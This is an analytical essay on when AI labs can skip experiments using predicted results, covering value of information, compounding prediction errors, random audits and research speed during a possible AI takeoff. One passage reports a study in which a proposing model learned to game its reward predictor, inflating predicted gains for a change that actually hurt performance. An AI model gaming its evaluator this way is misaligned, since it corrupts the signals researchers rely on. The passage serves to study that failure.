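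Calibration prevents this disappointment. Suppose a researcher has 16 proposals whose true gains have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has an independent error with the same standard deviation. The highest estimate averages 2.5, but that proposal's true gain averages only 1.25. Halving every estimate would leave the choice unchanged and make the forecast match the result on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the best correction for estimating the winner's value differs from the best one for limiting the loss from choosing the wrong proposal.

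Halving works here because the proposals come from a known population. Such a correction can fail when someone writes proposals to get high predictions. Lin and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained one language model to propose changes to other language models. Real runs would have cost too much, so a second model, GPT-6-sol, read 100 records of real experiments and predicted the gain from each proposal. They rewarded the first model for proposals with high predicted gains.

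When the predictor kept the same 100 records throughout training, the share of proposal pairs it ranked correctly fell from 72 percent early on to 37 percent by the end, which is worse than guessing. The proposing model had learned to write the kinds of proposals that the predictor overrated. One change to an optimizer had a predicted gain of between 0.7 and 1.25, in units that Lin and colleagues adjusted for each task, but it caused a loss of 1.46. That change's share of the proposals for that type of model rose from 30 to 79 percent.

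In the main version of the experiment, Lin and colleagues fixed most of the problem by pausing the training several times, running some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and adding the results to the predictor's records. After the first pause, the harmful optimizer change fell to 8 percent of the proposals for that type of model. The predictor continued to rank between 61 and 69 percent of pairs correctly. The experiment used 236 real runs, including the original 100, while the predictor rated many thousands of proposals.

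The predictor's 72 percent accuracy at the start was therefore weak evidence of how often it would be wrong once it was guiding the research. Studies that test a model on a fixed list of experiments, as Bansal and colleagues did, have the same limitation, because their error rates apply to proposals like the ones on the list. A research agent that learns from the predictions will soon write different proposals.

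Running only the top proposals also hides cases where the predictor underrates a good idea, because nobody tests it. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 proposals and runs the top 100. If 2 percent of the other 900 would have produced large gains, the laboratory misses 18 surprises. Running 100 of the rejected proposals at random would reveal 2 of them on average. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that such a check would reduce the average gain. When they used the same number of extra runs on random proposals instead of the top ones, the average gain from the trained model's proposals was about a third smaller.

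## From surprises per experiment to surprises per decision

To decide which experiments to skip, a laboratory needs to know how often its predictions fail, how often a failed prediction would change what it does next, and how much that change would be worth. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment* traces this kind of analysis to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work at Harvard in 1961. Five years later, Ronald Howard illustrated it with a construction company bidding for a contract. The most the company should pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid is the increase in expected profit from knowing it.

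### When an experiment is worth running

Before a run, a researcher usually knows what they would do without it. If the result supports that choice, the run has changed nothing. Let q be the chance that the result reverses the choice, L the average loss the researcher avoids when it does, and c the cost of the run in computing and delay. The expected gain from the run is q times L, so it is worth doing if

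qL > c

or, put another way, if q is greater than c/L. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give the general version for health research, where a study is cost-effective if the expected value of its data exceeds the cost of collecting them.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two ways of preparing training text, and the wrong choice would waste 30 days of later work. A small run to compare them takes 0.2 days, or about five hours. The run is worth doing if the chance that it reverses the developer's choice is above 0.2/30, or about 0.7 percent. Other run times and amounts of wasted work give very different thresholds.

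| Cost of the run | Loss from a wrong choice | Run it if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 day | 0.35% |
| 0.2 days | 30 days | 0.7% |
| 0.2 days | 1 day | 20% |
| 8 days | 30 days | 27% |
| 8 days | 7 days | never worth running |

A surprise rate can't replace q in this rule, because many surprises don't change the choice. If 2 percent of results surprise the developer and half of those would reverse the choice, q is 1 percent. The expected gain from the 0.2-day run is then 0.3 days, so the developer should still do it. If 30 percent of results surprise the developer but none could change the choice, the developer should skip every run. *Uncertainty and Denial* notes that information has no value in this sense only when it cannot affect the decision, and that people often want it even then.

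A more precise forecast usually lowers L as well as q. Suppose again that a researcher expects a change to raise accuracy by 0.5 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.5 to 1.5, and will adopt it if the gain is positive. With a bell-shaped forecast and no noise in the result, q is about 21 percent. When the change lowers accuracy, the average loss is 0.34 points. This is L, and multiplying it by q gives the run a value of about 0.07 points of accuracy. If the interval narrows to 0.2 to 0.8, q falls to 0.3 percent and L to 0.06 points. Narrowing the interval to about a third of its original width therefore reduces the value of the run by a factor of about 400.

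Noise lowers the value of a run because the researcher can put less trust in a result that contradicts the forecast. A run is therefore not worth doing if even a perfectly reliable result would not justify its cost, which gives a quick way to rule out some runs. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* (Dymock, Marsh and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut for clinical trials.

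L is easy to underestimate when other people will rely on the same result. Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect, now and later. A laboratory can do the same with projects. If ten teams would each lose three days by using the wrong optimizer settings, L is 30 days, even though no single team would think the run worth much. A result can also improve later predictions, as the records did in the experiments by Ji and Ding and by Wang and colleagues. A researcher who considers only the next choice will leave out that benefit.

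### Always predicting "no improvement"

The forecaster who always predicts "no improvement" is right about 97 percent of the runs in Karpathy's autoresearch experiment. But a laboratory that skipped all 700 runs on this advice would have missed the 20 improvements that Kahn reported. The forecaster's mistakes are all decision-changing surprises, because only an improvement would have made the laboratory change the program.

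The overall error rate treats a missed improvement and a wasted run as equally bad. Suppose a second forecaster marks 90 of the 700 changes as promising, including 18 of the 20 improvements. This forecaster makes 72 false alarms and 2 misses, for a total of 74 mistakes.

| Policy | Wrong predictions | Runs needed | Improvements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "no improvement" | 20 (3%) | 0 | 0 |
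| Run the 90 promising changes | 74 (11%) | 90 | 18 |
| Run everything | – | 700 | 20 |

The second forecaster is wrong more than three times as often as the first but would avoid 87 percent of the runs and keep 90 percent of the improvements. The decision to skip experiments should depend on the share of improvements among those each forecaster would skip, which is 2.9 percent (20 in 700) for the first and 0.3 percent (2 in 610) for the second.

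Whether even 0.3 percent is low enough depends on how much an improvement is worth. The 20 changes together cut the training time of the larger model by about 13 minutes, so it would take roughly 220 training runs of that model to save the two days spent on the search. If the same percentage gain carried over to a model that takes 100 days to train, it would shorten a single run by 11 days. The developer of that model therefore has reason to run experiments that a hobbyist could sensibly skip.

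Predictions about a whole type of change cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In one of Ji and Ding's autoresearch loops, lowering the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) from 0.2 to 0.15 did not help. The agent then raised it in three steps to 0.35, and every step improved the score. A seemingly reasonable rule against changing weight decay again after the first failure would have blocked all three improvements. Of the changes the loop kept, 87 percent belonged to types that had also produced failures.

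A laboratory can also use predictions to order experiments without ruling any out. It would start with the experiments that have the highest expected gain for the resources they need, and stop when the next one no longer seems worth running. Ji and Ding's loop worked partly this way, since it ran the most promising of several proposals at each step. It needed 54 experiments in an image classification task and 63 in a forecasting task to reach the scores that the ordinary loop reached in 100.

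### Errors in a chain of skipped experiments

Research projects build on earlier results, so a wrong prediction can spoil later work. A project might skip n experiments and need every predicted result to be right. If each prediction has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 50 skipped experiments, that chance is 36 percent at an error rate of 2 percent and 78 percent at an error rate of 0.5 percent.

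| Error rate per skipped experiment | Chance that 50 predictions all hold | Longest chain with at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 34 |
| 1% | 61% | 68 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 138 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 346 |

Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of consecutive predictions that a project can rely on. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes this point about AI agents, showing that a seemingly trivial gain in accuracy on one step can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can finish. A forecaster who improves from 99 to 99.5 percent accuracy may therefore save a laboratory many more runs than one who improves from 80 to 90 percent, because most chains of predictions would fail at either 80 or 90 percent.

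The skipping threshold also depends on where an experiment falls in the chain. Suppose each of 50 steps takes a day, and the researcher discovers a mistake only at the end and must redo everything from that step on. A wrong prediction at the first step means redoing 50 days of work, compared with one day for the last step. If each experiment takes 0.2 days, the researcher should skip the first one only if q is below 0.4 percent, but can skip the last one if q is below 20 percent. A reliable check after every ten steps limits the rework from any mistake to 10 days and raises the lowest threshold to 2 percent.

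Checks cost time too. Let K be the cost of a check in days and m the number of one-day steps between checks. If errors are rare and the researcher can find where a mistake entered, about m/2 days of work must be redone after each one. The average extra cost per step is

K/m + em/2

which is lowest when m is √(2K/e). If a check costs one day and e is 2 percent, the best interval is 10 steps and the extra cost is 0.2 days per step. That is exactly what it would cost to run every 0.2-day experiment, so skipping saves nothing. If e is 0.5 percent, the best interval is 20 steps, the extra cost is 0.1 days per step, and skipping saves half the cost of the runs.

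### Shared assumptions and later corrections

Errors in research are unlikely to be independent, because many predictions rest on the same beliefs. Suppose all 50 of a project's predictions assume that rankings from small models hold for large ones. Suppose also that this assumption has a 4 percent chance of being false, in which case half of the predictions are wrong. The average error rate is still 2 percent, or one wrong prediction per project, but the chance that no prediction is wrong is now about 96 percent, compared with 36 percent for independent errors. The few projects where the assumption fails have about 25 wrong predictions each.

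A good record is therefore less reassuring when errors are shared. A laboratory could complete a dozen projects without a wrong prediction and still have the same 4 percent chance that the next one is ruined. If errors were independent and had the same average rate, they would have shown up almost immediately.

Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can also underestimate how often the whole chain succeeds. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in business software and similar systems. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the tasks when it did them separately. If failures were independent, it would have completed 0.949²⁰, or about 35 percent, of the 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7 percent. Part of the difference came from the scoring, which checked only the final answer and the earlier results that later tasks needed. Failures were also clustered,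 since an agent that handled the early tasks in a system usually handled the later ones. Both effects may also occur in research projects, because some predictions turn out not to matter for the conclusion and a forecaster may understand one topic much better than another.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents that use software tools were 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence of actions if they had done so at the previous action. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent on a long task saves a wrong assumption in a table, a plan or a piece of code and later treats it as correct, so the final answer can be consistent but wrong. Laboratories that skip experiments run this risk when they log predicted scores next to measured ones. A forecaster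 who reads the log would then base new predictions on old guesses, which is a good reason to mark predicted results clearly.

The damage from an error depends heavily on how often someone notices it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a task as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. Suppose that 2 percent of steps introduce an error and that a contaminated project has a 10 percent chance per step of becoming impossible to repair. If nobody ever notices errors, every error eventually ruins the project. If there is also a 40 percent chance per step of finding and fixing the error, only one error in five does, and a 50-step project has a more than 80 percent chance of staying repairable. But in an analysis of 2,518 agent runs that the same paper cites, the agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often could not recover after the first one. A laboratory that leaves the checking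 to the agent that made the predictions can't assume a correction rate anywhere near 40 percent per step.

Asking more forecasters helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that judged the quality of other models' answers. The correlation between the mistakes of two judges averaged 0.21. Under the usual formula for equally correlated measurements, ten such judges are worth

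10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. These studies did not involve predicting experiments, but language models that have read the same papers could easily share a mistaken belief about a training method. If their wrong answers are also consistent with one another, then according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a search for contradictions will not find the mistake. Running the experiment will.

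### Questions that nobody tests

Logs of completed experiments overstate the risk of skipping an experiment, because researchers mostly run experiments when they are unsure of the result. Suppose a laboratory faces 1,000 questions. It is confident about 900 of them, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a surprise. The other 100 each have a 10 percent chance. If the laboratory runs experiments only for those 100, the surprise rate in its log will be 10 percent, although the rate across all 1,000 questions is about 1.1 percent.

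The log would still show 10 percent if the laboratory were badly overconfident. If the chance of a surprise on the 900 confident questions were 3 percent, the log would miss 27 surprises on average. The experts in *SciPredict* could often tell which results they could predict, but the language models could not, so a laboratory can't assume that the experiments it skips are the safe ones.

Selection also makes trends in a log misleading. If the laboratory used to run all 1,000 experiments and then began relying on the forecaster for the 900 predictable ones instead of running them, the recorded surprise rate would rise from 1.1 to 10 percent. Someone who read only the log might wrongly conclude that the research had become much harder to predict.

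The logs that researchers use to test forecasters have a related gap. Foster and colleagues judged each program by the best score its later versions reached, but the agent that produced their logs had always developed the highest-scoring program further. A program with a poor first score got fewer chances to improve, so the logs may understate its potential. They acknowledge this bias and base their main conclusions on new runs.

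A laboratory that skips every experiment whose result it confidently predicts cannot learn whether its confidence is misplaced. The best remedy is to run a random sample of the skipped experiments. The sample has to be random because researchers choosing for themselves would pick the cases they had doubts about and miss the confident mistakes. For model judges, Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend checking a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes the judges share.

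The surprise rate may be above zero even if random audits find no surprises. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n audits is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A laboratory that finds no surprises in 300 audits can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate among its skipped experiments is below 1 percent. To bring the upper limit below the 0.7 percent threshold in the earlier example, it would need about 450 audits without a surprise. A single surprise in 300 audits would raise the limit from 1 to about 1.6 percent.

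At 0.2 days each, 300 audits use 60 days of computing. A laboratory that skips only 300 experiments would have to run them all, so skipping them would save no computing. But if it skips 10,000, it saves 2,000 days, and the audits use only 3% of that. Audits also cause little delay, because nobody has to wait for them and they can run whenever chips are free.

An audit's results apply only to the forecaster and the proposals of the period it covers. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the predictor became worse than guessing as the proposing model learned what the predictor overrated, so a favorable audit from the beginning would soon have been out of date. If a laboratory skips 100 experiments a week, audits 3 of them, and the error rate suddenly rises to 5 percent, the first surprise would turn up after almost seven weeks on average. By then the laboratory would have acted on more than 30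 wrong predictions. More frequent audits make sense after any large change in the forecaster, the model size or the kind of experiment.

Audits should also concentrate on the mistakes that would do the most damage, because the rule of three limits how often mistakes happen but not how much damage they do. A wrong prediction that happens once in 500 skipped experiments and wastes a year of work loses an average of 0.7 days per skipped experiment, more than three times the length of a 0.2-day run. A laboratory might audit 10 percent of the skipped experiments on which a lot depends and 1 percent of the rest. When it estimates the overall rate, it would then count each surprise in the first group as 10 and each in the second as 100. Before counting a surprise, auditors should also repeat the run with a new seed, since at rates this low a few unlucky seeds could double the estimate.

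### Pilot runs

A short pilot is often better than either running an experiment in full or skipping it. Foster and colleagues' agent chose the better of two programs more often after longer pilots, but each extra minute helped less than the one before. Under the skipping rule, a longer pilot is worthwhile if the time it adds is less than the gain in accuracy times the time a wrong choice would waste. For example, going from 5 to 30 minutes raises accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, so the extra 25 minutes are worthwhile if a wrong choice would waste more than 25/0.043 minutes, or about 10 hours.

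| Pilot time | Correct choices | Extra time pays if a wrong choice costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None (best result) | 69.4% | – |
| 5 minutes | 78.5% | 1 hour |
| 30 minutes | 82.8% | 10 hours |
| 4 hours | 84.0% | 12 days |

These figures are rough because they are based on treating all wrong choices as equally bad and come from pairs without near-ties. They are still consistent with Foster and colleagues' decision to use five-minute pilots in an agent that had 24 hours for each task. No wrong choice could waste 12 days of that agent's time, and few could waste 10 hours. A developer about to start a month-long training run would have good reason to run the four-hour pilot.

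A pilot is useful only if it keeps the features that determine the result. Accuracy dropped severely when Foster and colleagues' agent removed the learning rate schedule (how the size of the adjustments changes during training) or simplified the random changes to the training data. Many of the full programs needed these features to work well. Most other changes to the training, such as a smaller batch size, did no harm.

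Research on chemical safety has studied the same trade-off between speed and precision. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compared two hypothetical toxicity tests, a rough one that takes a year and a precise one that takes five, for a regulator who acts only when fairly sure that a chemical is dangerous. If both tests gave results immediately, the precise one would be worth $36.7 billion and the rough one $31.4 billion. After subtracting the harm people would suffer during the wait, the rough test would be worth more, at $28.9 billion compared with $23.1 billion.

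The precise test was better for this regulator in two other cases, where the rough test was much less likely to give enough evidence to act. A quick pilot can fail in the same way. If its result is so noisy that no plausible outcome would change the researcher's mind, q is zero and the pilot is a waste of time even if it takes only five minutes.

### Early stopping

Researchers can also start the full run and decide along the way whether to finish it. Dymock and colleagues propose this for clinical trials. At each interim analysis, they compare the expected value of the next batch of patients with the cost of recruiting them, and they stop recruiting when the cost is higher. In a training run, each saved checkpoint could serve as an interim analysis. By then q has usually changed. A run far behind after a fifth of its training has little chance of reversing the choice, so the remaining four-fifths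 may no longer be worth running.

A researcher who looks only one step ahead can end a run too soon. The next tenth of a training run may be very unlikely to change anything, while the next half might. In Dymock and colleagues' framework, the value of the next batch is therefore only a lower limit on the value of continuing, and the value of perfect information is an upper limit. The researcher should continue if the lower limit minus costs is above zero, and stop if the upper limit minus costs is below zero. Otherwise, they have to estimate the value of several future steps, which quickly becomes too much to compute.

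A common scheme for comparing many training settings avoids this calculation. It starts all the runs, stops the worse half early, lets the rest train for twice as long, and repeats until one is left. If a full run uses 16 units of computing, taking 16 runs through four rounds of halving uses 48 units, compared with 256 for finishing them all. But the scheme discards slow starters, and Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change late in training. Because the discarded runs have no final score, a laboratory that wants to know how many of them would have won has to let a random few finish, just as it has to audit experiments it skipped entirely.

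### Continuing while the run finishes

When saving time matters more than saving compute, the researcher can start the run and continue working as if the predicted result had arrived. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the work that depended on it. Computer processors similarly save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and undoing the work after a wrong guess.

Suppose an experiment takes eight days, the prediction has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and an undetected mistake would waste 30 days.

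| Policy | Expected delay | Computing used | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the result | 8 days | 8 days | yes |
| Skip the experiment | 0.6 days | none | no |
| Continue on the prediction | 0.16 days | 8 days | yes |

By the skipping rule, waiting for the result is a bad choice here, because it takes eight days and avoids an expected loss of 0.6 days. If the researcher continues on the prediction while the experiment runs, they risk at most eight days of work, so the expected delay is 2 percent of eight days, or 0.16 days. This saves 0.44 days of expected delay compared with skipping the experiment, but uses eight days of computing. It is better than skipping if the researcher values 0.44 days of their time more than eight days on the chips. The laboratory also records every outcome this way, so it can measure its error rate without separate audits.

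Relying on a predicted result only works if the next step needs nothing else from the run. A researcher who plans to keep training the new model has to do the run first, because the model doesn't exist yet. The next step also has to be reversible, so a prediction isn't enough to justify releasing a model or committing months of computing.

Several predictions can be open at once, and if one is wrong, it spoils all the work that relies on it. If the researcher takes a new step every day and each result arrives eight days later, eight predictions are always waiting for confirmation. With independent errors, there is a 15 percent chance that at least one is wrong. Dymock and colleagues discuss a similar choice at the end of a trial, when the last patients have joined but their results are not yet in. The decision-maker can act at once on predicted results, but Dymock and colleagues warn that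 this depends on the context and on how much the decision-maker would mind if the real data later contradicted the choice.

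## What the base rate implies for research speed during a takeoff

Researchers who can predict an experiment well enough to skip it save the time they would have spent waiting for the result, and no more. Let f be the share of a project's total time that consists of waits they can skip. If nothing else changes, the project can go at most

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. If skippable waits take up half of the time, the limit is a factor of two, and if they take up 80 percent, it is a factor of five.

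### What counts toward the ceiling

The share f is a share of time, not of experiments. Suppose a project has 45 small runs of a tenth of a day each, then one large run of 40 days. A researcher who correctly predicts every small run skips 98 percent of the runs but saves only 4.5 of 44.5 days, so the project goes 1.1 times as fast. We can therefore infer little about speed from a surprise rate that weights every run equally, unless the runs are about equally long.

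Predicting the result of a training run saves time only if the run is on the longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose a team needs the results of an eight-day run and of two three-day runs that must be done one after the other on separate chips. The team waits eight days. If it can predict the result of the eight-day run and skip it, it still waits six days for the other two, so it saves only two days. Skipping only the three-day runs would save no time on this project, but it would free some chips, which a lab short of chips could use to start its next project sooner.

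The ceiling is much higher for researchers who also think faster. The table applies the formula to a project with two days of thinking and coding followed by eight days of training.

| Share of training time skipped | Speed-up, thinking at human speed | Speed-up, thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 12 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 5 | 500 |

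Raising the share of training skipped from 90 to 99 percent makes the project eight times faster for the fast researchers, but only a third faster for researchers who think at human speed. The fast researchers gain more because the experiments they can't predict take up nearly all of their remaining time. The rate of surprise therefore matters far more in a takeoff than it does now, and mistakes matter more too. If wrong predictions add an average of half a day of repeated training for the fast researchers, skipping 90 percent of the training makes the project 7.6 times as fast instead of 12.

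Faster thinking also changes which experiments are worth running. A 0.2-day experiment is worth running if it has more than a 0.7 percent chance of preventing a mistake that would waste 30 days. If those 30 days are thinking and coding, a researcher who works 100 times faster loses only 0.3 days, so the threshold rises to 67 percent. If they are training time, the threshold stays at 0.7 percent. Fast AI researchers could therefore guess freely when a mistake would waste only their own effort, but they would need very reliable predictions to start a long training run without testing first.

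Today's predictors achieve much less than the table allows. In tests by Foster and colleagues and by Ji and Ding, predictors cut the hours or experiments needed to reach a given score by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.9.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

According to one view, even a researcher with unlimited speed and perfect logic would have to experiment, because reasoning can't supply facts that nobody has observed. Better reasoning only helps the researcher choose more informative experiments. That skill, called research taste, also comes from experiments, because people and AI systems learn it mainly by doing research in a field, and their judgment goes out of date as the field moves on.

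This is a good argument against skipping all experiments, but it is compatible with skipping many of them. A predictor that has read the results of a hundred similar changes relies on experiments that someone already ran. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how many new experiments a well-informed researcher would still need.

Economists describe such disputes in terms of how easily one input can replace another. A common formula, here with equal weights, is

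progress = (½T^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where T is the amount of thinking and C the amount of computing for experiments, both relative to today. When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes √(TC). Forethought's five interviewees imagined 900 times as much thinking (30 copies of each employee, each 30 times as fast).

| ρ | Speed-up with 900 times the thinking | Limit with unlimited thinking |
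|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 30 | none |

The five researchers guessed, with high uncertainty, that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. These guesses correspond to values of ρ from −1 to about −0.07, so the researchers disagreed about whether the limit is a factor of two or is so high that it hardly matters.

The formula treats both inputs alike, so a strongly negative ρ also limits how much extra computing can help. If ρ were −0.5, unlimited chips would make today's researchers at most four times as productive. Yet laboratories have expanded their computing by many factors of ten since the early 2010s, much faster than their research staff, and they still want more. Defenders of a low ρ reply that models have grown as well. If progress depends on experiments close to the size of the latest models, laboratories may not be able to run many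 more of them than they could a decade ago. In that case, the growth in computing is weak evidence that thinking can replace experiments.

ρ depends partly on how well researchers predict results, since a researcher who can foresee a result can replace a run with thinking. A value that fits the history of human researchers might therefore be too low for AI systems that have read every log. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on six of their tasks. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently. That would save about 28 percent of the chip time, but the 95 percent interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

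### Small runs and large ones

Forethought's interviewees also estimated how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if AI systems designed experiments better, or ran them on smaller models wherever possible.

| Researcher | Better design | Smaller experiments | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% faster | 5% faster | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | some gain | more than the 1.5 to 2 times from fixing all bugs | about 3 times |
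| 3 | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | "massively" faster | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster | 3 to 10 times |

A tenfold speed-up removes 90 percent of the experimental time, while a 5 percent speed-up removes about 5 percent. These answers came from five people in the interviewers' own networks, so an average would mean little, and the reasons they gave are more useful.

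In interviews in March 2024, one researcher argued that there is a limit to how much choosing experiments well can help, because results are noisy and past experiments give limited guidance. The point about noise is right, but the point about past experiments is contradicted by Wang and colleagues, who found in 2026 that records of past experiments made a language model's predictions much more accurate. Another researcher thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, meaning that a few are worth far more than the rest. If so, better selection could bring large gains, but a predictor that rejected one of those few would do a lot of harm.

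The main objection to relying on small experiments is that their results may not carry over to larger models. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI. One of them said that frontier work includes finding training methods that work on large models but have never worked on small ones. Another suggested testing whether AI systems can work out scaling laws for a particular application. Owen lists predicting large-scale behavior from small experiments among the tasks that are harder to automate.

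Small runs are a better guide to scaling up a familiar recipe than to judging a new method. Marin's small runs predicted a large model's loss very accurately, but Marin already knew its recipe well. A new method has no established scaling curve. The transformer change that worked in a small model broke down in a larger one, so the small run would have misled anyone who relied on it.

Mistakes in the other direction are harder to see. When a method fails in a small model, researchers usually drop it, so nobody learns whether it would have worked in a large one. Some methods are known to fail in small models but work in large ones, because someone tried them at a large scale anyway, but these examples don't show how common such methods are. A laboratory could estimate that by testing a random sample of small-scale failures at full size, but this would be expensive and would use large runs,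 which are the scarcest kind.

A failed run can also be hard to interpret. An engineer in Owen's study asked what to conclude when an AI agent reports that a method from a paper failed, since the method may be bad or the agent may have made a mistake. A laboratory whose agents made fewer mistakes would learn more from each run and need fewer repeats. Its research would speed up even if it got no better at predicting results.

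### TasteVal's compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computation good choices save. On each of their eight tasks, such as selecting text for training a language model, a researcher designs experiments, a separate AI programmer runs them on a single chip, and the researcher interprets the results. The researcher is either an AI model or a human expert, and has up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the baseline.

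The compute multiplier is the chip time that the best human attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts seldom end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier would be higher against a typical expert than against the best human attempt.

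A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the same score with 57 percent less chip time (interval 13 to 77 percent). With the same saving, the project with two days of thinking and eight of training would take about five and a half days instead of ten. On these tasks, at least, there was considerable room to improve on good researchers, although one of Forethought's interviewees had said that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do".

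A model can save chip time by trying better ideas, stopping bad runs early or drawing better conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn do not separate these, so the multiplier does not measure how many experiments the model skipped. Accurate prediction probably explains only part of the multiplier, since models had closed only about half of the gap to the noise floor in the prediction test.

The tasks are also easier to learn from than most research at a leading laboratory, because they come with a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

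The models did well without new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn found no components that were new to the literature in 540 final submissions by AI models, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts. The human experts didn't invent any components for their final submissions either. But 40 hours on one chip may be too little for inventing new methods to be worthwhile, and past results are a good guide on tasks where combining known methods works well. A low rate of surprise on these tasks would not imply a low rate in research on new methods.

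### A singularity from taste alone

The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), so the models have been getting to good results much sooner. However, the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

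To find out what the trend would imply, Jaffe and Sherburn put it into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a "taste-only singularity", improvements in research taste are enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the one before. AI with better taste does faster research, which produces AI with still better taste. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the last, the model passes through infinitely many doublings in

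12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

If each doubling takes longer than the last, progress continues without a runaway acceleration. Even if doublings get shorter, something would stop the process before it reached infinity, so "takeoff" here means a temporary, self-reinforcing acceleration.

One input to the simulation is how fast taste improves as AI becomes more capable in general. The simulation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, had assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points on the index. In TasteVal, it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Using the TasteVal figure raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

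Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the recent trend will continue and that taste improves as quickly in a leading laboratory as it does on their tasks. They also assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve at the same rate. If those parts improve more slowly, the results are upper limits. But laboratories may not have trained their models for taste yet, and if they start, taste could improve faster.

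The jump from 51 to 88 percent also rests on an imprecise measurement. The 95 percent interval for the 4.6 points per doubling runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's assumption of 8. The higher probability also depends on a change of pace that was less than a year old. Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points, so using the older trend would have lowered the probability.

Jaffe and Sherburn used a second model, by Cunningham and colleagues, to estimate whether AI research could keep speeding itself up. The answer depends partly on how strongly progress responds to better researchers, a parameter that Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. With TasteVal's trend, if AI does all of the research, it keeps speeding up when the parameter is above about 0.21. If a third of the budget still pays for human researchers, the parameter has to be in the upper half of the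 range. If experiments also take more than about 30 percent of the budget, no value in the range is high enough.

### Whether the rate would stay the same

All the surprise rates in the earlier sections come from past experiments, most of them small and many of them chosen by people. The rate could differ in a takeoff even if predictors stayed equally good, because the mix of experiments would change. Suppose 2 percent of results are surprises when researchers adjust familiar methods, and 20 percent when they try something really new. If 5 percent of the experiments are of the new kind, the overall rate is 2.9 percent. If half are, it is 11 percent.

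A takeoff would probably shift the mix in that direction. AI researchers would quickly use up the obvious improvements to existing methods, and in the logs that Ji and Ding studied, models that had not seen past results predicted changes much less accurately after several successes. Researchers would also work with larger and more capable models than anyone has tested. A pilot on a weak model gave almost no sign of emergent misalignment, and the sharpest reversals in the Inverse Scaling Prize appeared only when models grew. AI systems may also propose unusual experiments, for which a record of human choices is a poor guide.

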